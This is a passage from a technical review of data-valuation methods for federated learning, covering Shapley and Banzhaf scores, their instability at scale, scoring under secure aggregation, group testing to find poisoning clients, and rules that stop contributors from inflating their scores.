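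Another of their methods assumes that most contributors have nearly the same value and only a few stand out. That assumption would suit a search for a handful of saboteurs, but the method also assumes that extra data never lowers the utility, which means that no contributor can be harmful.

The Banzhaf value can be estimated even more simply. Wang and Jia train models on random groups that each contributor joins with probability one half. A contributor's score is the average utility of the groups that include it minus the average utility of those that don't. The number of models needed to bring every score within a fixed error grows only with the logarithm of the number of contributors, and Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue has an estimator of this kind. However, the error has to be smaller than the effect being measured, and that effect is tiny when there are many contributors.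 With 1,000 contributors, nearly all random groups have between 450 and 550 members, so the score measures the effect of adding one contributor to about 500 others.

### Scores from a single training run

In-Run Data Shapley, the method from *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoids measuring groups altogether. In its linear form, an example's score is its gradient alignment with the validation data, added up over the steps that used it:

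$$\phi_z\approx\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{\text{val}})\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z),$$

where w_t is the model at step t, η_t is the step size, z is the training example and z_val is the validation example. A contributor's score is the total for its examples, so each additional contributor adds only the work for its own data.

The formula counts an example's effect on the step in which it appears, but that step also changes the model from which all later steps start. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Shapley*, add the later effects and adapt the method to federated learning. Each client estimates how much its examples improve the validation loss during its own training and uploads the results. The server weights them by the client's share of the data, which gives the immediate part of the score. For the later part, it estimates how much of the resulting change Δ in the global model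 survives further rounds:

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\Bigl[\prod_{l}(I-\eta H_l)\Bigr]\,\Delta$$

H_l is the Hessian in round l, and I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave Δ unchanged. Multiplying full Hessians would take far too long, so the method keeps only the 20 strongest directions in each round. In the examples Zeng and colleagues plotted, the later part of the score hardly changed after about 20 rounds.

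In tests by Zeng and colleagues on two image datasets, their method took 985 seconds on average for 100 rounds, compared with 481 seconds for training without scores. The federated Shapley value took 48,283 seconds, and the extended method of Sun and colleagues took 61,438. Zeng and colleagues don't state how many clients they used, although the speed advantage probably depends on it. They judge the scores by the accuracy of a model whose weights depend half on the scores and half on the amount of data, and they report no detection rate. Because clients calculate and upload the immediate part of the score themselves, a dishonest client could report a better number.

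### How small the scores become

Even if the organiser could compute Shapley values exactly, the average value would be very small with so many contributors. If 1,000 contributors together reach an accuracy of 0.80, their Shapley values average 0.0008. When the organiser measures an accuracy near 0.80 on 10,000 validation examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, five times the average Shapley value.

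Comparing two models on the same examples removes most of this error, because only the examples on which the models disagree affect the difference. If adding a contributor changes 1 percent of the predictions, for better or worse, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.01 / 10,000) = 0.001, which is still larger than the average score.

Suppose 950 contributors each raise accuracy by 0.0008, 50 each lower it by the same amount, and the organiser measures each contributor's effect with an error of 0.001. Excluding everyone with a negative score would remove about 39 of the 50 harmful contributors and about 200 honest ones.

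A validation set of 250,000 examples would cut the error to 0.0002, and hardly any honest contributors would score below zero. Repeating the measurement 25 times over different rounds or joining orders can achieve the same if different predictions change by chance each time. But if a contributor's data always affects the same few validation examples, repetition removes little of the error, and the organiser needs new examples. Using the loss instead of accuracy may also help, because the loss changes even where the prediction stays the same. A crude attack hardly requires these measures. If a client lowers accuracy by five points in one round by spoiling 5 percent of the predictions, the standard error is about 0.0022, so the drop is about 22 standard errors from zero.

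Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out how fast scores shrink. They hold one owner's dataset fixed and add more and more owners, drawn at random from the same population. The utility depends smoothly on the mix of data in the pool. When the owner joins a group of k others, it makes up roughly 1/k of the pool, so its effect is roughly proportional to 1/k. Averaging over all group sizes gives

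$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1}{I}\Bigl(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}\Bigr),$$

where I is the number of owners, n_i is the size of the owner's dataset and n̄ is the average size. The signal c_i measures how far the owner's data differ from the population in a direction that affects the utility. It is positive for data that improve the mix and negative for data that worsen it.

The last part of the formula multiplies the signal by 0.28 for ten owners, 0.052 for 100 and 0.0075 for 1,000. A bad owner's score therefore shrinks toward zero by a factor of about 38 as the pool grows from ten owners to 1,000, but the error from a given validation set may not shrink at all. Half of the sum for 1,000 owners comes from groups of fewer than 24, so about half of the score describes the data's effect on models trained with far fewer owners than the real one.

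Tamine and colleagues also show that an estimate is useful only if its error shrinks faster than the score. For sampled joining orders, their guarantee requires many more than I²/(ln I)² orders, which is about 21,000 when I is 1,000. The formula leaves out the benefit of having more data of the same kind, and they acknowledge that their assumptions don't cover utilities from complex training procedures.

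Jia and colleagues show that if no single example can change the trained model much, dividing the total value equally comes close to the true Shapley values. An organiser could then pay everyone the same with only small errors, but equal scores can't identify the bad contributors.

### Rankings that change between runs

Changing only the random seed can reorder the scores. Wang and Jia tested this on 20 images with five seeds. The Shapley and leave-one-out rankings had almost nothing in common across seeds, while the Banzhaf rankings had a rank correlation of 0.856. On a larger set of CIFAR-10 images, less than 10 percent of the images that Shapley or leave-one-out ranked lowest stayed in the lowest group in every run, even when that group was as large as half of the data.

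They explain this with a safety margin, the smallest total error in the measured utilities that could reverse the order of two data points. The margin assumes that one point is better than the other by at least τ on average at every group size. The total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all groups. For 20 data points, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for the Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out depends on very few groups, so an error in one of them can reverse the order, whereas the Banzhaf value weights all groups equally.

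These margins look smaller once the errors are added up. Twenty data points form about a million groups. If each utility is off by a typical amount σ, the total error is about 1,024σ. In the worst case, the Banzhaf ranking is safe only if σ is below half of τ. The limit is about 1/80 of τ for the Shapley value and 1/1,000 of τ for leave-one-out. With more contributors, τ is likely to shrink.

A stable ranking can still be consistently wrong. Wang and Jia flipped 10 percent of the labels in 13 datasets, trained neural networks and flagged the lowest-scoring tenth of the examples. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score was 0.22 for Banzhaf, 0.15 for Shapley and 0.09 for leave-one-out, while random flagging would score about 0.10. Nearly four out of five images flagged by Banzhaf, the most stable method, had correct labels. Banzhaf did better than Shapley on eight of the datasets and worse on four. On one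 of those four, a set of fraud records, Shapley scored 0.65 and Banzhaf 0.47.

Later comparisons vary other choices besides the seed. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, changed details of the utility, such as how it treats very small groups. For 2 to 5 percent of all data points, depending on the dataset, these choices decided whether a filter that drops the lowest 10 percent would remove the point. That is 20 to 50 uncertain cases for every 100 points removed. The Banzhaf value was much more stable than the Shapley value when they changed the treatment of small groups, but about equally unstable under the other changes. Tamine, Heymann and colleagues (2025), however, report in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* that the Banzhaf value is consistently more robust.

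Scores for whole clients also vary, even when there are only a few clients. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, trained more than 20,000 federated models with three or five honest clients, using eight rules for combining updates and 70 seeds. The clients differed mainly in how much data they had, so the study used dataset size to define each client's correct share of the reward. When the sizes were very unequal, clients' shares were off by more than 10 percent on average, even under the best rule. No rule was best in every setting. When the sizes were nearly equal, giving every client an equal share was more accurate than using any of the scores.

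Two years later, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) tried averaging in *FedRandom*. Their server picks one of five combining rules at random in each round, repeats the whole training 30 times and averages each client's scores. The scores from these runs varied at least four times less than scores from eight fixed rules. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because every run mixes the same five rules, while the fixed rules differ by design. The averages also moved closer to the clients' shares of the data, but the median reduction in distance was only about 11 percent across the 36 settings that the paper tabulates. Thirty training runs are practical for five companies with a small image model, but hardly for a large language model.

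A provider's score also varies with the sample it happens to hand over. A hospital's records from one year might score differently from the next year's, even if nothing about its patients or record-keeping has changed. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, note that earlier methods for valuing data relative to a distribution do not estimate this variation for whole providers.

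### Clients that miss most rounds

In a large federation, the server usually selects only a few clients per round. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an absent client's exact Shapley value for that round is zero, so the server needs to consider only the clients that took part. With 1,000 clients and ten in each round, it has to test 1,024 groups per round instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

But partial participation also leaves the server with very little evidence about each client. After 100 rounds, each of the 1,000 clients has taken part once on average, and about 37 percent have never taken part. Their total is zero (apart from an equal share of the initial model's utility), the same as for a client whose data made no difference. After 1,000 rounds the average is ten, but about 3 percent of clients have still taken part fewer than five times. A server that excludes clients with low totals will therefore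 exclude some only because they were rarely selected.

Dividing the total by the number of rounds a client took part in corrects for this, but timing still matters. Accuracy usually rises quickly in the first rounds and slowly later, so there is more credit to share early on. Zeng and colleagues consider it right that two clients with identical data receive different values if one joins early and the other only in the final rounds. In their test, between 50 and 100 percent of the clients took part in each round. When a client drops out, its earlier updates continue to earn credit until they reach a fixed number of rounds. Unequal scores for identical data are a disadvantage for a defence, because the same bad data may look better or worse depending on when it arrives.

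To save computation, Ghosh and colleagues also let the server calculate scores in only some rounds. If it chose only the rounds with the largest change in utility, a client that missed them would get no score. Their scheduler is therefore also designed to give all clients a similar chance of taking part in a scored round.

They report that the mean squared error of the scores fell as the number of clients grew, and call this result less intuitive. The error may have fallen only because the scores themselves shrank. If every score and every error became ten times smaller, the mean squared error would fall by a factor of 100, but the ranking would be no more reliable.

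### Tests with many contributors

Li and colleagues designed FedBary, their distance method for clients who won't show their data, partly for federations with more than 100 clients. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of clients. With intermediate datasets of 100 points, FedBary took one minute for five clients and 21 minutes for 100. Computing exact federated Shapley values took 31 minutes for five clients and three hours and 20 minutes for ten. They give no Shapley times for more than ten clients.

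The detection tests used only five clients. In one test without a validation set, four clients had similar clean images and the fifth had noisy ones. The noisy client was the farthest from the average of the clients' data. Within datasets, the method found all the images with added noise but was relatively poor at detecting wrong labels, which barely changed the distances.

The table compares these tests with others that had many contributors or measured detection.

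| Test | Contributors | Share that was bad | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamine and colleagues | 50–3,500 | none | error of the approximation |
| Li and colleagues, timing | 5–100 | not part of the test | running time |
| Li and colleagues, noisy images | 5 | 20% | detection |
| Tang and colleagues | 100, ten per round | up to 70% | accuracy of the final model |
| Sun and colleagues, photographs | 100, about ten per round | not given | accuracy of the final model |
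| Ghosh and colleagues, timing | 4–64 | not part of the test | running time and error |
| Ghosh and colleagues, dishonest clients | 4 or 8 | 25% | detection |
| Zeng and colleagues | not given | not given | running time and accuracy of the final model |

Tamine and colleagues trained no model in the test with 3,500 contributors. They generated random data points for each contributor, used a simple formula as the utility and compared three estimators with their own approximation. The estimators came closer to the approximation as the number of contributors grew, and all the experiments finished in under a minute on ordinary processors. The test supports their mathematics but doesn't show whether anyone could find a bad contributor among 3,500.

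Ghosh and colleagues ran 132 timing tests with a limit of 12,000 seconds each. Exact scoring finished in 96, and their faster method finished in 125. But none of the detection tests in the table has more than eight contributors, and the only reported result from the tests with 100 clients and known attackers is the model's accuracy.

FedBary and the gradient alignment used by Tang and colleagues partly avoid the problem of shrinking scores. Both compare one client's data or update with a fixed reference, so the score doesn't shrink when more clients join. A client whose images are mostly noise is just as far from the validation set in a federation of 1,000 as in one of five. However, these scores don't measure how much the client changed the joint model, which weakens the case for using them to divide money. They also don't show whether a client supplies something that the others lack.

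Some detection tests have 1,000 or more contributors if each example is counted as coming from a separate contributor. Tamine and colleagues treat this as a special case of valuing datasets. The OpenDataVal tests had 1,000 examples each, but they mostly used logistic regression, which is quick to retrain and hardly varies between runs. Wang and Jia's CIFAR-10 test, where nearly four out of five flags were wrong, is probably a better guide to results with neural networks.

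## Scoring contributors whose updates are encrypted

Most of the scores for federated clients need the server to see each client's update. Many federations hide the updates, because an update can reveal a lot about the client's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. In common models, certain parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who sees a phone's update can list the words its owner recently typed.

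Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The sum reveals that somebody in the group typed a particular word, but not who typed it. Federated averaging needs only the sum, so secure aggregation doesn't change the resulting model.

### How the masks work

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 4, 7 and 1, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as on a two-digit counter. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 35.

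| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 +20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | −50 +35 | 92 |
| C | 1 | −20 −35 | 46 |

The numbers sent add up to 212, which wraps around to 12, the true sum. A real update has a separate mask for every parameter.

If C loses its connection before sending, its masks stay in the other two numbers and make the sum wrong. Clients therefore give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand, and the server can rebuild the missing masks if enough of the others help. A dishonest server could remove a client's masks by claiming that the client had dropped out, so each client also adds a second, private mask, and the others will help remove only one of the two.

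A server that receives 74 can't tell whether A's update was 4 or 90, so it can't compute FedIF's dot product or Krum's distances, or combine the updates of a chosen group to get a federated Shapley value. The only groups it can test are nobody (the old model) and everybody (the new one). *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that fully encrypting the local models also lets an attacker submit any parameters it likes.

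### Scores computed from the sums

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that every client knows its own update. A client can add its update to the old model to get the model with only its own update, or subtract it from the new model to get the model with everyone else's updates. With nine clients, this raises the number of testable groups from two to 20, out of a possible 512.

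Their first score, Fair-Private, averages what a client adds when it joins last and what it adds when it joins first:

$$\alpha_i=\tfrac12\bigl(\,[v(M)-v(M-U_i)]+[v(M_0+U_i)-v(M_0)]\,\bigr)$$

Here M₀ is the old model, M is the new model, and Uᵢ is the client's share of the change. The server then scales the scores so they add up to v(M).

Each client has to compute its own Fair-Private score, which invites dishonest reporting. The second score, Everybody-Else, therefore leaves out client i's own measurements and is proportional to

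$$\sum_{j\ne i}\bigl(\,[v(M)-v(M_0+U_j)]+[v(M-U_j)-v(M_0)]\,\bigr).$$

Each term measures the combined contribution of all clients except j. Client i is in every group, while each other client is missing from one, so the total reflects client i's contribution more than any other client's.

The table applies both scores to the three contributors from the first section, where C's bad labels lower accuracy from 80 to 72 percent.

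| Score | A | B | C | C's share of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.007 | $9 |
| Fair-Private | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.049 | $68 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.174 | $242 |

All three scores rank C last, but C would still get almost a quarter of the money under Everybody-Else. Before scaling, the gap between two clients' Everybody-Else scores equals the gap between their α values divided by (N − 1)², where N is the number of clients. The two scores should therefore give the same ranking if everyone reports honestly. With nine clients, however, the Everybody-Else gaps are 64 times smaller, so everyone is paid nearly the same. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtract the lowest score from all the others before comparing methods. This restores the relative gaps but, like the scaling in FedIF, gives the lowest client a zero.

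### What the scores assume and reveal

The method assumes that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives. It also assumes that clients train honestly on their real data, take part in every round, and don't collude or split their identities, though they may be selfish about their scores. Every client needs a copy of the same test set, which it could train on.

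These assumptions suit competing companies that want to divide money. They are awkward for a defence against poisoning, since they rule out poisoners.

The server never sees an individual update, but it receives each client's measurements, which show how well the model performs with only that client's update and without it. The paper's privacy condition restricts which models a score may use, but not what the reported numbers reveal, and any score that works will show the server whose data are poor. The sums also carry information about the clients as a group. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) finds that they are enough for a dishonest server to mount its own poisoning attack.

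### Ranking and detection with up to 15 clients

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared their rankings with the federated Shapley value, computed with all updates visible. They used three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, with uneven data. The table gives the range of average rank correlations over the four datasets after ten rounds.

| Clients | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
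|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74–0.93 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| 9 | 0.55–0.82 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.89–0.95 |
| 12 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.84–0.91 |
| 15 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.84–0.87 |

Adding one more measurement per client to leave-one-out makes a large difference, probably because the Shapley value depends heavily on what clients add to small groups. The scores' correlations with the Shapley value fall as more clients join, because the scores still use only the smallest and largest groups. With nine clients, the correlations were somewhat lower, between 0.83 and 0.98, when the Shapley values came from full retraining. Scores that agree closely with the Shapley value can still miss bad clients, for the same reasons that the Shapley value itself can.

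The detection test had nine clients with similar data, one of which flipped its labels. A run counted as a success if the attacker got the lowest score, and there were ten runs per dataset. Both new scores succeeded more often than leave-one-out or cosine similarity, and nearly as often as the federated Shapley value. The paper shows these rates only in a chart.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The server was in effect given the number of attackers, which was one, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The attacker also apparently reported its own measurements truthfully, which a real saboteur would have no reason to do.

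### Testing overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) avoids relying on clients' reports by giving the server several smaller sums of updates instead of one large one. It borrows the idea from group testing, which finds infected people in a large population by testing them in overlapping groups. Suppose exactly one of four clients is bad. The server requests the sum of the updates from clients 1 and 2 and the sum from clients 1 and 3, then checks how well each resulting model works.

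| Bad client | Group {1, 2} | Group {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | fails |
| 2 | fails | passes |
| 3 | passes | fails |
| 4 | passes | passes |

Each row is different, so two tests identify the bad client without the server seeing any single update.

The example works only if exactly one client is bad. If all four are honest, both groups pass and the server wrongly identifies client 4 as bad. If clients 2 and 3 are both bad, both groups fail, so the server excludes client 1, which is honest, and keeps the two attackers.

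A third test, of clients 2 and 3, would show whether both are bad or only client 1 is. But it would also undo the encryption, because adding the first two sums and subtracting the third leaves twice client 1's update, from which the server can work out the others. Even two tests can reveal a single client's update. If both groups pass, the server excludes client 4 and adds up the other three clients' updates. If these updates come from the same round as the tests, subtracting the sum for clients 1 and 2 leaves client 3's update.

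Xhemrishi and colleagues choose the groups with error-correcting codes, which limit this kind of leak to a known amount. In their main experiments, they put 15 clients into eight groups of four. No combination of the eight sums isolates fewer than four clients, so each client's update is hidden among four instead of 15. Their proof covers the group sums but not the later sum of updates from the clients that pass.

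Larger groups would give more privacy, but a group can clear its members only if all of them are honest. With one bad client among 15, a random group of four contains only honest clients 73 percent of the time, and with five bad clients only 15 percent. For groups of eight, the figures are 47 percent and 0.7 percent. A bad client also has less effect on the average of a larger group, so it is harder to detect.

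If every group contains a bad client, a perfect test fails every group and the server flags every client. The test used in the experiments sorts the groups into clusters and always passes the cluster that does best on 100 validation images, so if no group were clean, it would clear some of the attackers.

The group test is also noisy. When attackers relabelled one class as another, it was wrong about 9 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 20 percent on skin images. In the four-client example, two independent tests with those error rates would both be right only 83 and 65 percent of the time, respectively. FedGT allows for this by assuming that 5 percent of test results are wrong and estimating how likely each client is to be bad. Some of the errors on skin images occurred because FedGT flagged honest clients whose unusual data made the model worse.

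In a test on CIFAR-10, five of 15 clients relabelled horses as deer, and without a defence the model mistook 38 percent of horses for deer. The better of FedGT's two decision rules for this attack cut the figure to 5 percent, close to the 4 percent achieved by a server that knew who the attackers were. But overall accuracy was 76.5 percent, lower than the 78.1 percent without any defence, presumably because FedGT had also excluded honest clients. When the attackers instead shifted every label by one, FedGT reached 76.8 percent accuracy, compared with 78.5 percent for a geometric median, a form of robust aggregation that works under secure aggregation without identifying any attackers.

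### Repeating the tests

A server gets more evidence about each client if it tests the model in every round. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, score clients using only the summed updates and the list of participants from each round. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its clients gain a point and those of the previous round lose one. If a round makes the model worse, its clients lose a point. Over many rounds with random selection, clients with bad labels tend to get lower scores.

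The paper treats this as a privacy leak, "a bug, rather than a feature", and suggests ways to stop it, such as hiding who took part. A defender can use the same information, but an honest hospital may not want others to know its records are poor.

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) applies these rules to FedGT's groups, comparing groups within a round and across neighbouring rounds. Its experiments used 15 clients and trained models for 20 rounds. The table gives F1 scores on CIFAR-10 with uneven data. The first column of scores gives the score a server would get by flagging every client.

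| Attackers | Flagging everyone | FedGT, best single round | FedGT, repeated | Quality Inference, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

With five or seven attackers, a single round of FedGT did worse than flagging every client. Quality Inference did much better, but its results varied a lot between runs. When the clients had similar data, both repeated methods scored at least 0.96.

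Repetition weakens privacy because the groups change from round to round, while late in training each client's model hardly changes. The server can then combine sums from neighbouring rounds almost as if they came from the same one. In the four-client example, it could test {1, 2} and {1, 3} in one round and {2, 3} in the next, and recover a close approximation of client 1's model. *Detect & Score* leaves open how to design groups that prevent this.

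*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) evaluates only the combined model, not group sums. Clients report the model's loss on their own data, and the server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the clients that took part in the previous round. This reveals no extra sums, but the server again relies on evidence from the clients.

### Phones

Bonawitz and colleagues designed secure aggregation for phones and suggest that 10,000 out of 10 million users might take part in each step. They calculate that with about 16,000 users, each phone would send roughly twice as much data as it would without encryption.

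No test of Fair-Private, Everybody-Else, FedGT or Quality Inference came close to that scale. Tests of the first two used at most 15 clients, and tests of FedGT used at most 30. Fair-Private and Everybody-Else also need every client to take part in every round, which phones can't do. *Detect & Score* tried to adapt FedGT to phones by testing one group per round, but this gave no meaningful results.

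Quality Inference is the only one of the four designed for phones, and its largest test had 100 clients, with ten in each round. Pejó and colleagues found that its rankings became less accurate as the number of clients grew. If each round used 10,000 of 10 million phones, a phone would take part once in 1,000 rounds on average, and its update would be one of 10,000 in the sum.

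## Contributors who raise their own scores

Some scores for encrypted updates rely on measurements that the clients report themselves. Everybody-Else leaves a client's own measurements out of its score but still uses them to score the other clients. Suppose client C, whose labels are mostly wrong, reports the accuracy with its data alone as 0.60 instead of 0.20, and the accuracy without its data as 0.50 instead of 0.80. C's total before scaling stays the same, but A's and B's totals fall to that level, so C's share of $1,000 rises from $242 to $333.

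The model is no worse than before, but A and B lose money. Researchers have designed scoring rules to stop clients from gaining like this by exaggerating how useful their data are or by registering under several names.

### Exaggerating during retraining

In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) study federations that score clients by retraining. After the clients have trained the final model on their real data, the server asks them to train again on various parts of that data and measures each resulting model. A client can use different data from what the server asked for, and the server can't check because it never sees the data.

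Each client's dataset consists of blocks, such as the apartment listings from one region, and its score is the sum of its blocks' scores. Any score that satisfies the linearity axiom is a weighted sum of utilities:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\beta_i(S)\,v(S)$$

S ranges over all sets of blocks, and the weight β_i(S) doesn't depend on the measurements. The score can be written as this weighted sum because any utility function is a sum of simple ones, each of which is zero for every set of blocks except one. Because the score is linear, the server can score these simple functions separately and add the results. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out all have this form. A client's score therefore rises when a utility with a positive weight is measured as higher, or one with a negative weight as lower. The client takes part in many of these measurements.

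Suppose client A holds blocks a₁ and a₂, and client B holds block b. A's score, the sum of its two Shapley values, is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac23 v(a_1,a_2,b)+\tfrac13 v(a_1,a_2)+\tfrac16\bigl[v(a_1)+v(a_2)\bigr]-\tfrac16\bigl[v(a_1,b)+v(a_2,b)\bigr]-\tfrac13 v(b).$$

If any one block gives an accuracy of 0.60, any two give 0.80 and all three give 0.90, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.30. The term v(a₁, b) has a minus sign because if a₁ and b do well without a₂, then a₂ can't be adding much. So A gains if the model trained on a₁ and b does badly, and A is one of the two clients that train it. If A lowers both v(a₁, b) and v(a₂, b) to 0.50, and trains on both of its blocks whenever the server asks for a model trained on just one of them, its score rises to 0.77 and B's falls to 0.13, while the final model's accuracy stays at 0.90.

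The organiser of a pooled dataset retrains the models itself, so contributors can't exaggerate in this way. The federated Shapley value also avoids the problem, because the server combines updates it already holds. A client sends one update per round and can't send a different one for each group.

### Making honesty the best strategy

Zheng and colleagues prove which linear scores make honest reporting the best strategy. Any measurement that uses only part of a client's data must have zero weight. A measurement that uses all of it must never have negative weight in that client's score, and its weights in the other clients' scores must never add up to a positive number. The client can then gain only by making the models that use all of its data as good as possible.

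Their score, Truth-Shapley, meets these conditions by treating each client's whole dataset as a single player. In the example it gives A

$$\tfrac12 v(a_1,a_2)+\tfrac12\bigl[v(a_1,a_2,b)-v(b)\bigr]=0.40+0.15=0.55.$$

The only negative term is v(b), which B measures without A. A second Shapley calculation divides the 0.55 between A's two blocks. This step uses measurements on parts of A's data, so A could presumably still shift value from one block to the other, but it couldn't raise the total.

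The guarantee is that honesty gives a client the highest expected score, given what it expects the other clients to report. This standard comes from auction theory. The main assumption is that each client believes its real dataset is the best one it could use, whichever other clients take part. That is reasonable for a company that wants the joint model to succeed. A company that kept its best records out of the final model would violate the assumption, because it could raise its score by using them during valuation.

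A poisoner could also raise its score by training the final model on bad data and switching to clean data when the server measures its contribution. Zheng and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoners. They leave for future work the case of clients who want both to damage the model and to raise their scores.

In the tests, three clients held 11 or 12 blocks in total. The clients held listings from different regions in the apartment test and different facts about the same customers in the bank test. In the diabetes test, both the patients and some of the facts differed. Over 90 runs, one randomly chosen client exaggerated. The table gives the increase in its score.

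| Score | Apartments | Bank customers | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large because the honest scores were close to zero. In the apartment test, the client's score rose from about 0.004 to about 2.

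The zeros for Truth-Shapley follow from its formula. The simulated clients misreported only where they could expect the weights to bring them a gain, and under Truth-Shapley they never could. The tests therefore confirm the mathematics but give little evidence about clients who violate the assumption.

Exaggeration can also harm later models if the server uses the scores to choose their training data. When the server kept only the two highest-scoring apartment blocks, the attack lowered accuracy from 89.9 to 83.5 percent under the Shapley value, but accuracy stayed at 90.6 percent under Truth-Shapley. However, choosing data by a truthful score doesn't always give the best selection. With six blocks, accuracy under attack was 92.9 percent with the Banzhaf value and 92.1 percent with Truth-Shapley.

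Honest clients also bear a burden, because the number of retrained models doubles with each additional client and with each block added to the largest dataset. Ten clients with ten blocks each would require on the order of a million retrained models.

### Registering more than once

Truth-Shapley treats every registered client as one player, so a provider's total score can depend on how many accounts it registers. Suppose two providers hold copies of the same dataset, and one copy is enough for the full utility of 1. Whichever provider joins first gets all the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them registers twice with the same dataset, the three accounts are equally likely to come first, and that provider receives 2/3 in total. With k accounts it would receive k/(k + 1), although the model hasn't changed.

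The same thing can happen when the datasets complement each other. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, describe two providers whose data are useful only together. Each again has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two accounts and the model needs all three parts, each account gets 1/3, so the provider with two accounts gets 2/3. They use this example to prove that no rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also make identity splitting unprofitable in all cases.

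Splitting a dataset can also lower a contributor's total score. If B's dataset is enough on its own, but A's is useful only when both halves are present, A's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when A registers the halves separately, because each half then earns credit only if it is added after the other half and before B's dataset.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, give a condition under which splitting pays on average when all the data come from the same source. If g(s) is the average gain in utility from adding one example to a group of s, the condition is

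$$g(s)-g(s+1)>g(s+1)-g(s+2).$$

It holds if each additional example helps less than the one before, and the drop in benefit gets smaller each time. Many learning curves have this shape, as do the accuracies of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 in the earlier example, where Truth-Shapley gives A 0.55. If A registers its two blocks separately, each of the three accounts gets 0.30, so A receives 0.60 in total.

An organiser could charge a fee for each account to deter contributors from splitting into several. Burnat and Davidson calculate that when every one of n providers is essential to the model, a provider's first extra account gains it (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) of the total value. This is 1/6 with two providers and 0.000998 with 1,000, where the average payment is 0.001. The organiser can't tell which accounts are extra, so it would have to charge for all of them. With 1,000 providers, a fee high enough to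 deter splitting would take almost everything an honest contributor earned.

### Adding up the values of single examples

Lee and colleagues remove the incentive to split data across accounts. They score each example with the ordinary Shapley value and give each provider the sum of its examples' scores, which they call the Faithful Group Shapley Value. An example's score then stays the same if it is moved to another account. Their faithfulness axiom requires that a provider's score not depend on how the other providers divide up their data. They prove that the sum is the only score that satisfies this axiom together with group versions of the four Shapley axioms.

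In the example with two identical datasets, suppose half of a dataset is enough for full utility. A provider that splits its examples between two accounts then gets 2/3 if the organiser scores accounts, but only 1/2 if the organiser adds up the values of single examples.

Lee and colleagues estimate this sum directly, without computing a value for every example. If a provider holds a share α of the n examples, its score is approximately

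$$\alpha\,\bigl[v(\text{all})-v(\text{nobody})\bigr]+\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}d_s.$$

To find d_s, the organiser draws random groups of s examples in which the provider has its usual share. It compares adding one of the provider's examples with adding one from another provider, and averages the difference in utility. A provider whose examples are no better or worse than the rest is therefore paid in proportion to how many it supplies. The approximation needs utility to change smoothly and is less accurate for small groups, so they need more direct sampling.

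The number of measurements grows only slightly faster than the number of examples, whereas adding up the best available estimates for single examples takes roughly the square of the number of examples. This is a large reduction, but 50,000 examples would still require training tens of thousands of models. For models that produce nothing useful from very little data, Lee and colleagues suggest padding small groups with uninformative examples, such as ones with shuffled labels.

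The new score was tested on royalties for an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands. The utility function measured how well the model could reproduce images of a particular brand. An existing royalty method treated each account as one player. Under that method, Google's and Sprite's shares grew substantially when each brand split its images between two accounts, with 20 in one and ten in the other. Both then received more than Vodafone, even for images of a Vodafone logo. The shares from the new score remained stable.

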